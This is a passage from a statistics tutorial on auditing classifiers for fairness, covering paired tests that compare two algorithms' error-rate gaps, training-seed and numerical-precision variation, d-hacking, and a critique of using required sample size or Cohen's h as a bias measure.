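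Δ = (FNR of 1 in B − FNR of 2 in B) − (FNR of 1 in A − FNR of 2 in A) = 2 − 0 = 2 points

Each bracket now compares the two algorithms on the same people. If both algorithms get a case right, or both get it wrong, the case cancels out. Chouldechova and G'Sell prove that Δ depends only on the cases where the algorithms disagree. Suppose the disagreements in the example are as follows:

| | Both right | Only algorithm 1 wrong | Only algorithm 2 wrong | Both wrong |
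|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 187 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Group B | 86 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

To get the standard error, give each case a score of +1 if only algorithm 1 is wrong, −1 if only algorithm 2 is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Let b be the number of +1s in a group, c the number of −1s, and n the number of cases. The average score is (b − c)/n, and the average squared score is (b + c)/n. The variance of the average score is therefore

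Variance = [(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n

For group A this is (0.03 − 0) / 200 = 0.00015, and for group B it is (0.06 − 0.0004) / 100 = 0.000596. The groups contain different people, so the variances add:

z = 0.02 / √(0.00015 + 0.000596) = 0.02 / 0.0273 = 0.73

The two-sided p-value is about 0.46, so the audit provides little evidence that the algorithms' gaps differ. The 95% interval for Δ runs from −3.4 to 7.4 points, so switching to algorithm 2 could reduce the gap by about 7 points or increase it by about 3.

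With only 12 disagreements, the normal curve is a rough approximation. An auditor can get an exact p-value by randomly swapping the two algorithms' results on each case and counting how often Δ is at least 2 points in either direction. This gives 0.59, or 0.48 with the mid-P adjustment. But swapping assumes that the algorithms are interchangeable on every case, a stronger null hypothesis than equal gaps.

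Chouldechova and G'Sell keep the signs of the gaps because two algorithms can have gaps of the same size in opposite directions. If one algorithm's gap is 5 points against group B and the other's is 5 points against group A, Δ is 10 points even though the gaps are equally large. When both gaps clearly point in the same direction, as they probably do in the example, a nonzero Δ means that one algorithm is more unequal than the other.

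### McNemar's test

McNemar's test compares two algorithms' error rates on the same cases, without regard to demographic groups. It also uses only the disagreements:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

McNemar's statistic is 2 / √6 = 0.82 in group B, with a p-value of 0.41, and 0 in group A. McNemar's test examines the difference between the algorithms within each group, and the test for Δ compares those differences between groups. The variance formulas are the same, except that McNemar's has no squared term because b and c are equal on average under its null hypothesis. Omitting that term from the test for Δ would change z by less than 0.01 here.

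McNemar's test alone cannot show whether one algorithm is less biased than another. Suppose algorithm 2's FNR is 2 percentage points lower than algorithm 1's in both groups. With enough cases, McNemar's test would show a significant improvement in each group and overall, but the gap between the groups would be the same for both algorithms. Running the test separately in each group and comparing whether the results are significant would repeat the mistake from the start of this section.

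### Why shared cases usually raise power

If the auditor had tested the algorithms on separate samples with the same error rates, the variance of Δ would be the sum of the variances of the two gaps. The standard error of Δ would be 4.9 points instead of 2.7, and the p-value would be 0.69.

The shared sample is better because some cases are hard for any algorithm. In group B, both algorithms missed the same 8 people, while unrelated errors would have produced only about 1.2 shared misses. If the sample happens to contain many blurred photographs from group B, both gaps will be too large, but the difference between them will barely change. In terms of variances,

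Variance of Δ = variance of gap 1 + variance of gap 2 − 2 × covariance of the gaps

The covariance is positive when the algorithms tend to fail on the same cases. Testing both on the same cases doesn't increase power if their errors are unrelated, and it reduces power if each tends to succeed where the other fails.

Detecting a small difference takes many cases, even when both algorithms are tested on the same ones. If the rates of disagreement stayed the same as in the example, the auditor would need about 15 times as many cases for 80% power to detect a true Δ of 2 points, or roughly 2,930 truly positive cases from group A and 1,465 from group B. With separate samples, each algorithm would need about 48 times as many cases as in the example.

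*Differential Parity* (Yu, Xi and Shetty, 2021) develops the same test for any two sets of decisions, including those of human decision-makers, and a version for separate samples. It compares the paired and separate-sample versions using beauty ratings of 5,500 photographs of faces. It treats each test's result on all the photographs as the truth, then repeats the test on 10,000 random halves. The paired version missed far fewer differences. Its error rates were below 10%, but this is probably optimistic because the halves came from the same photographs used to establish the truth.

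An auditor can usually run two algorithms on the same cases, but two human recruiters seldom review the same applications. For such situations, Yu and colleagues train a model on one person's decisions and measure how far each person deviates from it within each group. The difference between these deviations estimates what the paired test would have measured.

### What has to be the same for both algorithms

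Published audits often come from different developers, who may have used different data and methods. As in the police evaluations, an algorithm can pass a test for a gap of zero more easily when there are fewer cases. The table shows about how often algorithm 1 would pass Pearson's test at an alpha of 0.05 if its true FNRs were 5% and 12%.

| Truly positive cases from A and B | Chance of passing |
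|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | 64% |
| 200 and 100 | 42% |
| 400 and 200 | 16% |
| 800 and 400 | 2% |

Now suppose a competitor has an algorithm with true FNRs of 5% and 9%, a gap of only 4 points, and tests it on 2,000 and 1,000 cases. The algorithm will fail the test about 98% of the time. A customer comparing the two results would probably choose the algorithm with the larger gap over the one from the more careful developer.

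Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) report in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* how much the amount of data mattered in their earlier comparison of speech recognition systems. The 95% interval for the difference between two systems' accent gaps excluded zero for only 5 of the 36 pairs of systems, and for gaps between the sexes it excluded zero for none. On another data set with roughly 11 times as much labelled speech, 47% to 78% of the intervals excluded zero.

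A comparison of two algorithms should use the same people, group labels and true classes for both, because samples of equal size can still differ in difficulty. It should also use the same error measure, since the algorithm with the smaller gap in false negative rates between groups can have the larger gap in false positive rates, as the COMPAS dispute suggests.

Gaps in error rates depend on the decision threshold. A useless algorithm that classifies everyone as positive has no FNR gap, because its FNR is zero in both groups. Chouldechova and G'Sell compared COMPAS with a simple count of prior offences, using 6,150 defendants. They chose cutoffs that labelled similar shares of people high risk, 39% for COMPAS and 42% for the count. The accuracies were also similar, at 66% and 64%, but the two methods classified 32% of the defendants differently. Among young men, the racial gap in FPR was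 large for COMPAS and almost zero for the count.

When places or resources are limited, it is sensible to set the thresholds so that both algorithms classify the same share of people as positive. Otherwise, the auditor could set each algorithm to the threshold its user will apply. Under either rule, the auditor should not adjust one algorithm's threshold on the test data without adjusting the other's.

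Both algorithms also have to be tested with the same test statistic, alpha and tolerance. Algorithm 1 fails Pearson's test at 0.05 but passes with Yates's correction. If each developer chose its own tolerance for an equivalence test, algorithm 1 could pass and algorithm 2 could fail, even though algorithm 1 has the larger observed gap. Algorithm 1's 90% interval of 1.1 to 12.9 points is within a tolerance of 13 points, while algorithm 2's interval of −0.5 to 10.5 exceeds a tolerance of 10.

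### Testing whether a better algorithm is possible

Sometimes there is only one algorithm, and the question is whether a fairer one could do the job equally well. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, propose a test for this, with US disparate-impact law in mind. The null hypothesis is that no permitted algorithm is both fairer than the current one and more accurate for each group. The steps are:

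1. Split the data at random into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find a promising alternative, by any method.
3. Use the second part to test whether the alternative is more accurate for the first group, more accurate for the second group, and less unequal. The bootstrap supplies a p-value for each of these, and the largest of the three is the p-value for the split.
4. Repeat with several new splits and take the median p-value.
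5. Reject the null hypothesis if the median is below half of alpha.

Taking the largest p-value means the alternative has to pass all three tests, much as both one-sided tests have to reject in TOST. Alpha is halved because the median p-value can be below a cutoff only if at least half of the splits have p-values below it. If each split has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, on average 2.5% of the splits give one, so the chance that half or more of them do is at most 5%.

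Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to a hospital algorithm that enrols the 3% of patients with the highest risk scores in a care programme. Their data covered 43,202 White and 5,582 Black patients. Because the programme is for the sickest people, they measured accuracy by how many chronic illnesses the enrolled patients in each group had the following year. In one split of the data, enrolled Black patients averaged 6.37 illnesses and enrolled White patients 5.14, so Black patients had to be sicker to get in. An alternative algorithm based on simple linear regression raised these figures to 7.37 and 7.22, which nearly closed the gap.

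The median p-value over five splits was below 0.001. At an alpha of 0.05, Auerbach and colleagues also showed that the disparity could be reduced by up to 68% without losing accuracy for either group. The improvement was so easy partly because the hospital's algorithm predicted patients' costs instead of their health.

A rejection is convincing even if the search for an alternative algorithm was crude. If the test does not reject, either there were too few data or the search was too weak, and the p-value does not show which. A company defending its algorithm should therefore not be the only one searching. The standard is also strict enough that algorithm 2 could not pass it as a replacement for algorithm 1 if accuracy meant a lower FNR, because both algorithms make the same number of errors in group A.

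### Variation between training runs

A standard error calculated from test cases applies only to one trained model. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a number called the seed determines them. If the developer retrains the model with a new seed, the gap in error rates between groups may change.

Ginjala and colleagues measured how much the random seed changes the error rates of a speech-to-text system. They adapted the system to 460 hours of recordings six times, changing only the seed. The word error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points across the six runs. That is 2.7 times the width of the usual 95% interval for a single run, which was 1.76 points.

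That ratio compares the range across six seeds with the width of a 95% interval. Six values from a normal distribution span about 2.5 standard deviations on average, while a 95% interval is 3.9 standard errors wide, so the standard deviation between seeds is about four times the standard error. However, the data did not identify the speakers, so the interval could not account for repeated recordings of the same person and may be too narrow.

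Ordinary checks would not have revealed the problem, because the six runs' error rates were within 0.04 points of each other on speech similar to the training data. On a more varied collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded one test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the interval for the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates became nine times narrower, but the variation between seeds hardly changed.

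More training data helped with most of the measures. The seed mattered more than a major design choice, how strongly the system compresses audio, in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours of training data and in 6 of 30 with 960 hours. Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that six runs are too few to estimate the variation precisely.

The appropriate test depends on the claim. A hospital that will use one trained model needs to know only about that model, so the test for Δ is enough. A researcher who claims that one training method is fairer than another must also account for variation between training runs.

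Suppose each method's gap in the example has a standard deviation of 2 points between training runs. The standard error for comparing one run of each method is then √(2.7² + 2² + 2²) ≈ 3.9 points, and even unlimited test cases would reduce it only to 2.8. Training each method ten times and averaging the gaps would lower that minimum to 0.9.

### Choices made after seeing the results

In the example, the conclusions depend on the significance level and on whether the test is one-sided. The table uses the pooled z-test for both algorithms, and the alternative hypothesis in the one-sided tests is that group B has a higher FNR.

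| | p-value | Alpha 0.10 | Alpha 0.05 | Alpha 0.025 | Alpha 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1, two-sided | 0.028 | Reject | Reject | Do not reject | Do not reject |
| Algorithm 1, one-sided | 0.014 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Do not reject |
| Algorithm 2, two-sided | 0.102 | Do not reject | Do not reject | Do not reject | Do not reject |
| Algorithm 2, one-sided | 0.051 | Reject | Do not reject | Do not reject | Do not reject |

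A critic of both algorithms can use a one-sided test at the 0.10 level, which both fail. The seller of algorithm 2 can use a two-sided test at 0.05, which only algorithm 1 fails. The seller of algorithm 1 can argue that testing two algorithms requires a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the cutoff to 0.025, and both algorithms pass a two-sided test at that level. Each choice has a respectable justification, so someone who read only one report could not tell that its author had chosen the test for its result.

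Developers can also choose among models or data. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) define d-hacking, short for discrimination-hacking, in *D-Hacking* as selecting a model because it looks fair on a particular sample. They trained four kinds of model to reduce the difference in selection rates between men and women on each of ten random splits of the data. In mortgage data from Boston, the kind that was clearly the least fair on average had the smallest difference of the four on one of the splits. The same happened with a German credit data set.

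A team that tries many models and keeps the one with the smallest observed gap is partly selecting for luck, even if it doesn't mean to. If ten versions of algorithm 1 all had a true gap of 7 points, and the team tested each on a new sample the same size as the example's, the smallest observed gap would average about 1.5 points. The remedy is to test the chosen model again on cases that weren't used to choose it.

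### Numerical precision

Even when the model, data and threshold are fixed, the software that runs the model can differ in settings such as how coarsely it rounds numbers. Coarser rounding makes the model faster and cheaper to run, but it can also move a score near the threshold to the other side.

Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, studied how rounding affects fairness audits for income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. Changing only the arithmetic, to a common but less precise number format, changed 41 of a language model's 204,204 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another, often for different people. No audit verdicts changed in the tests they had planned in advance. In a later check with census survey weights, one gap moved from 4.999 points to just over the limit of 5.

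They then tried the reduced-precision configurations that companies commonly use to run models, some of which also round the stored weights or use different software. Of 60 verdicts on whether a gap was within 5 points, 17 had a 95% sampling interval that contained the limit. The configurations changed 6 of those 17 verdicts and none of the other 43.

Zhang and Chu made this division after seeing the results, and it did not hold at every decision threshold. Changing the threshold reduced one configuration's gap from 7.4 points to 4.6, even though the original interval, from 6.5 to 8.1, excluded 5. The interval reflects how the gap might vary if different people were sampled, but does not account for changes in the model's decisions.

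A changed verdict is weak evidence that the gap itself has changed. When Zhang and Chu ran a larger language model with 8-bit numbers, its gap in selection rates between men and women fell from 5.7 percentage points to 4.2, and the model went from failing the bias test to passing it. But the share of people it selected had also risen, from 45% to 54%. When they adjusted the threshold to select the original number of people, the gap was 5.4 points and the model failed again.

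The same configuration also met a limit on the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, which fell from 5.2 points to 3.9. The paired 95% interval for that change, −2.7 to 0.2 points, included zero. As with algorithms 1 and 2, the data did not show a difference in the gaps, even though the verdicts differed.

For comparison, when Zhang and Chu retrained a small neural network with a new seed, 3.4% to 8.0% of its decisions changed, depending on the task, as did 6 of its 60 verdicts. Training randomness is therefore usually a bigger concern than rounding, but rounding can change a model after it passes the audit, when a company moves it to cheaper hardware.

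### What a test plan should fix in advance

Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their fairness tests before running them, record every analysis, and report exploratory results separately. Zhang and Chu add that the auditor, not the company under audit, should decide which software configurations to test. A plan for comparing algorithms 1 and 2 might look like this:

| Choice | Plan |
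|---|---|
| Models | Both algorithms as trained, in the software and numerical precision that the user will run |
| Cases | 2,930 truly positive people from group A and 1,465 from group B, one record each, with both algorithms run on every case |
| Measure | FNR |
| Threshold | Each algorithm labels 20% of applicants positive, with cutoffs set on separate data |
| Main test | z-test of the difference between the signed gaps, two-sided |
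| Alpha | 0.05, with no other main test |
| Smallest difference that matters | 2 points, with 80% power to detect it |
| Missing data | Exclude a case for both algorithms if its true class or group is unknown |
| Timing | One test, after all the cases have arrived |
| Other analyses | Report all of them, labelled exploratory |

If the auditor also wants to judge each algorithm separately, the plan needs a tolerance, a null hypothesis and a correction for the extra tests. The plan should also specify what will happen if the result is inconclusive. For example, a buyer could keep the current algorithm or choose the cheaper one.

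Registering a plan is less useful when the data already exist, because the author may have looked at them first. Black and colleagues suggest that regulators could instead test models on data that the developer has never seen. Regulators would have to replace those data regularly, because a developer who submits enough versions can learn to pass even a hidden test.

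## The required sample size as a measure of bias

The previous section compared two algorithms by the difference between their gaps. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues instead propose measuring an algorithm's bias by the number of cases per group, N, that a test would need to detect its gap. The more the groups' error rates differ, the fewer cases the test needs, so a smaller N means more bias.

They compute N with the arcsine formula from the section on power, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the two groups' error rates:

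N = (z_alpha + z_power)² / {2 × [arcsin(√ε₁) − arcsin(√ε₂)]²}

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues calculate the required sample size, N, from the error rates already measured and treat it as a measure of the classifier's bias. Someone planning an audit would instead choose a gap worth detecting and calculate how many cases to collect. For algorithm 1 in the previous section, with FNRs of 5% and 12%, N is about 260. For algorithm 2, with FNRs of 5% and 10%, N is about 460, so algorithm 2 counts as less biased.

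### Why alpha and power do not affect the ranking

It seems odd for a measure of bias to depend on alpha and power, which have nothing to do with the classifier. The paper's answer is a short proof. Alpha and power appear only in the top of the formula, and the error rates appear only in the bottom. If we calculate N for the same classifier with two different settings and divide one by the other, the error rates cancel:

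N₁ / N₂ = [(z_alpha1 + z_power1) / (z_alpha2 + z_power2)]²

The published values use a one-sided alpha of 0.05 and 90% power. The right-hand side is the same for every classifier, so switching to a two-sided alpha of 0.01 with the same power multiplies every N by 1.74. The required sample size rises from about 260 to 452 for algorithm 1 and from about 460 to 803 for algorithm 2.

The order stays the same, and algorithm 2's N is still about 1.8 times algorithm 1's. The absolute values change, so an N of 300 can be interpreted only with the alpha and power used to calculate it. For this reason, Ivrissimtzis and colleagues use N only to rank algorithms. The values of N below use the paper's settings unless stated otherwise.

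### Five face matchers

The paper's real data come from *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* (Wu and Bowyer, 2023), which tested five face matchers, programs that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Wu and Bowyer picked 90 people from each of eight groups defined by race and sex, and five photographs of each person, of relatively poor quality to make the test harder. Five photographs form ten pairs, so each group supplied 900 pairs that a matcher should have accepted. A matcher's FNR is the share of these pairs it rejected when its threshold was set so that it wrongly accepted 1 in 100,000 pairs of different people.

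The table shows the results for Asian women and men. The ranks in brackets run from the least biased matcher (1) to the most biased (5).

| Matcher | FNR, women | FNR, men | Difference in points | Ratio | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 20.2% | 14.8 (5) | 1.73 (1) | 154 (2) |
| 2 | 18.4% | 5.6% | 12.9 (4) | 3.32 (5) | 101 (5) |
| 3 | 18.4% | 6.9% | 11.6 (2) | 2.68 (2) | 135 (3) |
| 4 | 18.8% | 7.0% | 11.8 (3) | 2.68 (3) | 131 (4) |
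| 5 | 10.0% | 3.2% | 6.8 (1) | 3.11 (4) | 214 (1) |

Matcher 1 has the largest difference in error rates between the sexes but the smallest ratio, because its error rates were high for both. Ranking by ratio therefore places it first, as the least biased, and matcher 5 fourth, although matcher 1 rejected Asian women 3.5 times as often as matcher 5 did. Ranking by the required sample size, N, places matcher 5 first and matcher 1 second.

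The measures often disagree about which matcher is the least biased between women and men:

| Race | By difference | By ratio | By N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | Matcher 5 | Matcher 1 | Matcher 5 |
| Black | Matcher 5 | Matcher 4 | Matcher 4 |
| Indian | Matcher 2 | Matcher 2 | Matcher 2 |
| White | Matcher 5 | Matcher 1 | Matcher 4 |

For white people, each measure picks a different matcher. A buyer who cared only about this comparison could justify three different purchases.

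### Between the difference and the ratio

The next table combines two of the paper's illustrations. In the first three rows the difference stays at 10 points, and in the last three the ratio stays at 2.

| Error rates | Difference | Ratio | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 10% | 10 points | Undefined | 42 |
| 20% and 30% | 10 points | 1.5 | 319 |
| 10% and 20% | 10 points | 2 | 213 |
| 20% and 40% | 20 points | 2 | 88 |
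| 5% and 10% | 5 points | 2 | 463 |

If the difference between two groups' error rates stays constant, the required sample size N falls as the classifier becomes more accurate, because error rates near zero vary less from sample to sample. The measured bias therefore rises. If the ratio of the error rates stays constant instead, N rises as errors become rarer, because the difference between the rates shrinks. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues prove that both patterns hold for all error rates up to 50%.

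For small rates, arcsin(√ε) is almost equal to √ε, so N depends on the difference between the square roots of the error rates. This is a compromise between the ordinary difference, which compares the rates themselves, and the ratio, which in effect compares their logarithms. For example, error rates of 1% and 4% have square roots of 0.1 and 0.2, and rates of 9% and 16% have square roots of 0.3 and 0.4. The second pair has a larger difference (7 percentage points rather than 3) and a smaller ratio (1.8 rather than 4), but the values of N are fairly close, at 419 for the first pair and 376 for the second.

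N is also the same whether it is computed from error rates or accuracies. Algorithm 1's error rates of 5% and 12% have a ratio of 2.4 and its accuracies of 95% and 88% have a ratio of 1.08, but N is about 260 in both cases.

### What happens as errors disappear

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues think that people have largely overlooked how bias measures behave near zero error, and that this will matter more as classifiers improve. A classifier with error rates of 0.1% and 0.2% for two groups has an error ratio of 2, while one with rates of 0.001% and 0.02% has a ratio of 20, even though the second classifier rarely makes an error for either group. As both rates approach zero, the ratio can approach any value or fail to converge.

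As the error rates approach zero, the difference between them also approaches zero and N grows without limit, so the bias vanishes by either measure. The growth of N does not depend on the arcsine formula. Suppose every group's error rate is below 1/n². A sample of n cases then contains no errors with a probability of at least (1 − 1/n²)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. No sensible test would report a difference in a sample without errors, so the required sample must be larger than n. This argument works for any number of groups.

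The paper also describes N as how much an algorithm can be used before its bias becomes detectable. With error rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, N is about 25,000. An airport that checked 1,000 people from each group every day would collect that many cases in 25 days, but a clinic that saw 25 truly positive patients from each group every month would need more than 80 years.

When one group's error rate is twice the other's and both are low, the two groups' samples of N cases together contain roughly 70 to 75 errors, whatever the exact rates are. N therefore mostly measures how many cases it takes to observe that many errors.

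### Other formulas give other rankings

The proof about alpha and power applies only within one formula. The table shows the number of cases needed per group, rounded up, under four sample-size formulas for one classifier with error rates of 0% and 10% and another with rates of 20% and 42%.

| Formula | 0% and 10% | 20% and 42% |
|---|---|---|
| Arcsine | 42 | 74 |
| Likelihood-ratio test | 60 | 75 |
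| Wald test (unpooled variance) | 78 | 72 |
| Pearson's test (pooled variance) | 80 | 74 |

The classifier with rates of 0% and 10% is more biased by the first two formulas and less biased by the last two. The likelihood-ratio test formula, from SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, and the Wald test formula, which *From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes* (2026) uses to plan clinical studies, contain the same factor for alpha and power as the arcsine formula. Each formula's ranking is therefore the same for any choice of alpha and power, but the rankings differ between formulas.

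The formulas normally agree much more closely than this. For rates of 5% and 10%, a two-sided alpha of 0.05 and 90% power, UVA StatLab's *Proportion tests* gets 582 cases per group from the pooled formula and 568 from the arcsine formula. With rates of 0% and 10%, 42 cases per group would contain only about four errors, all in one group, which is too few for any of these approximations.

With 42 cases per group, Fisher's one-sided test rejects equality only if the classifier makes at least five errors in the second group, since four give a p-value of 0.058. Its exact power is therefore about 41%, not 90%. Fisher's test needs 78 cases per group to reach 90% power. Pearson's test rejects equality with only three errors and reaches 90% power with 52 cases per group, but it is unreliable with so few errors.

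Vorburger and Munoz (2009), in *Approximations to Power When Comparing Two Small Independent Proportions*, found the same problem more widely. For rates of 0.1% and 10% with 30 cases per group, the arcsine formula estimates the power at 73%, but the exact power of Fisher's test is 17%. A continuity correction similar to Yates's lowers the estimate only to 34%. The correction works much better in larger samples. For rates of 0.1% and 2% with 300 cases per group, the exact power is 62%, the corrected estimate is 66% and the uncorrected estimate is 86%.

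Part of the disagreement in the table comes from poor approximations, since Pearson's test needs 52 cases per group for the first classifier, not 80. But the tests themselves can also disagree. Suppose the second classifier's error rates are 20% and 44%. It makes enough errors for the approximations to work well, and they give about 63 cases per group for Pearson's test and 71 for Fisher's. The first classifier, with rates of 0% and 10%, is then more biased than the second by Pearson's test (52 cases against 63) but less biased by Fisher's (78 against 71).

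Ivrissimtzis and colleagues expect other tests to produce different rankings, and leave the question for later work. The choice of test is a bigger limitation than the choice of alpha and power because, although the auditor chooses all three, no constant converts one test's N into another's.

### When alpha and power can change the ranking

In the formula for Pearson's test, alpha and power multiply different terms. For groups of equal size, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give it as

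N = {z_alpha × √[2p̄(1 − p̄)] + z_power × √[p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]}² / gap²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The proof no longer works, because nothing cancels when we divide one N by another. With equal groups, however, the ranking survives anyway. A little algebra shows that

2p̄(1 − p̄) = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) + gap² / 2

If we divide both sides by gap², the two quantities under the square roots always differ by exactly one half. So a classifier with a larger value for one also has a larger value for the other, and a larger N at any alpha below 0.5 and any power above 50%.

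This no longer holds when the groups differ in size, because the pooled rate then depends on which group is larger. The next table shows the total number of cases for an audit with two cases from group A for every one from group B, calculated with the general formula from SAS at a two-sided alpha of 0.05.

| Error rates | 80% power | 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% in A and 12% in B | 528 | 723 |
| 12.3% in A and 5% in B | 545 | 712 |

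The first classifier needs fewer cases at 80% power and so counts as more biased, but at 90% power the second one does. The two are nearly tied, and this change in power would not reverse the ranking if the difference in N were clear. But near ties are common in practice. For example, matchers 3 and 4 have an N of 135 and 131 for Asian people.

### Cohen's h

The arcsine version of N is closely related to a much older measure, Cohen's h, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen popularised as a way to express the size of a difference between two proportions. Champely, in *Effect size calculation for proportions*, the manual page for a widely used R function, gives it as

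h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

Putting this into the arcsine formula gives

N = 2 × (z_alpha + z_power)² / h²

Ranking classifiers from the largest N to the smallest therefore gives the same order as ranking them from the smallest absolute value of h to the largest. Algorithm 1 has an h of 0.26 and algorithm 2 has an h of 0.19, and calculating these values doesn't require choosing alpha or power. The sign of h also shows which group is worse off, whereas N is the same whichever group that is. Matcher 5, for example, had a higher FNR for women than for men among Asian and white people but a lower one among Black and Indian people.

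Like N, h has sensible values when error rates are near zero. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) uses h partly because it is defined for every pair of rates from 0 to 1, with values between −π and π.

Researchers already use h to measure fairness. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares how often pedestrian detectors for self-driving cars miss people from different groups. With more than 100,000 cases, even trivial differences in miss rates can be statistically significant, so the paper reports h, which does not depend on the number of cases. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues convert h into a required sample size to make it easier to interpret.

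Cohen suggested calling an h of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These values correspond to an N of about 430, 70 and 27. He advised researchers to avoid these labels if their field had something better. FNRs of 1% and 3% give an h of 0.15, which is below Cohen's value for "small", although the classifier misses people in one group three times as often as in the other.

The idea behind N applies more broadly than h, since an auditor could calculate the sample size for a test of many groups at once. For two groups and the arcsine formula, though, h contains the same information in a simpler form.

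### Estimated rates are not exact

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues treat the measured error rates as exact. They present this as a strength because it separates the amount of bias from the uncertainty in measuring it. Any measure of effect size does the same, including the plain difference between error rates. But readers can easily mistake a single required sample size, N, for a result that already accounts for chance.

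For Indian people, matcher 2 had a true positive rate of 96.00% for women and 96.11% for men, and the paper reports an N of 536,364. With 900 pairs per group, the gap is one pair. If the matcher had accepted one more pair of photographs of women, the rates would have been equal and N infinite. Rounding the rates also changes N, because the exact fractions, 864 and 865 out of 900, give an N of about 525,600.

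An interval shows how little such values establish. The standard error of h is approximately √(1/n_A + 1/n_B), whatever the error rates are. Laurencelle and Cousineau (2023), in *Analysis of proportions using arcsine transform with any experimental design*, call this the main strength of the arcsine scale, although they warn that it is less accurate for extreme rates in small samples. Converting the ends of a 95% interval for h into sample sizes gives these results:

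| | Cases per group | N | 95% interval for N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher 1, Asian people | 900 and 900 | 154 | 95 to 295 |
| Matcher 5, Asian people | 900 and 900 | 214 | 120 to 470 |
| Algorithm 1 | 200 and 100 | 260 | 70 to 64,000 |

The matchers' intervals overlap heavily, and they should be wider, because the 900 pairs came from only 90 people. The overlap does not prove that the matchers are equally biased, since both were tested on the same photographs, but it is a good reason not to rely on the ranking without a paired test like the one in the previous section.

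The estimated N also depends on the size of the audit. Suppose a classifier has a true FNR of 8% in both groups, so that the true N is infinite. An audit with 200 positive cases in one group and 100 in the other will still show some gap, and half of such audits will give an N below about 2,500. With ten times as many cases, half will give an N below about 25,000. A fair classifier from a developer who audits it on a lot of data would therefore tend to look much less biased than an equally fair one from a developer with little data.

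*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) warns about this kind of problem when comparing groups. It describes quantifying uncertainty as crucial and calls for measures that are not systematically higher or lower in smaller samples. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* shows that several common classification metrics have this bias, especially when the groups differ greatly in size.

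### Groups of unequal size

The paper assumes equal samples from both groups and suggests leaving other arrangements to particular applications. This assumption does little harm with the arcsine formula, because the variance on the arcsine scale depends only on the number of cases. A two-to-one split therefore raises the total required sample size by 12.5% for every classifier.

Other formulas are more sensitive to it. As an earlier section showed, the Wald test requires stronger evidence against a classifier that does worse on the smaller group. The unpooled sample size formula, which *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design* gives for groups of different sizes, has the same flaw. If group A has twice as many cases as group B, with a two-sided alpha of 0.05 and 80% power, this formula gives a total of 622 cases for a classifier with error rates of 5% in A and 12% in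 B. It gives only 482 for a classifier with the rates swapped, which therefore counts as more biased. Pearson's formula reverses the order, with totals of 528 for the first classifier and 584 for the second.

*A Covariate-Adjusted Homogeneity Test with Application to Facial Recognition Accuracy Assessment* (2023) found a similar sensitivity for a different test, which compares the accuracy of groups of raters. The minimum sample size depended on the ratio of the group sizes and on which group had more raters.

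### Detectable is not the same as harmful

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues suggest that the required sample size, N, may match how people perceive bias. They show two pairs of 900-dot grids in which black dots represent errors. One pair has 0 and 9 black dots, and the other has 441 and 450. The difference is obvious in the first pair and almost invisible in the second, though it is 1 percentage point in both. N is likewise much smaller for the first pair, at 427, than for the second, at about 42,800. They propose experiments to test whether people judge real classifiers this way, but have not run any.

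Extra errors that are hard to see matter just as much to the people they affect. In both pairs of grids, nine more people in one group get a wrong result. The classifier with error rates of 0% and 10% would miss 100 more people in one group than in the other if it screened 1,000 sick people from each. The classifier with error rates of 20% and 42% would miss 220 more, yet by the arcsine formula it is the less biased of the two.

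A developer can also raise N by making a classifier worse. Adding 20 percentage points to both groups' error rates, from 0% and 10% to 20% and 30%, raises N from 42 to 319, so the classifier would count as much less biased although it fails more people in both groups. The ratio of the error rates has the same flaw, but their difference stays at 10 points.

Someone who used N to choose between algorithms would therefore also have to look at the error rates. The paper does not say how to convert N into an amount of bias. It mentions 1/N and −log N as candidates but finds no clear reason to choose either. Any such function would have to account for how much an error harms the person it affects, which the number of cases needed to detect a gap does not measure. An auditor who wants a single number on this scale would do better to report h with its sign and a confidence interval, next to the two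 error rates, and use N only to plan the next audit.
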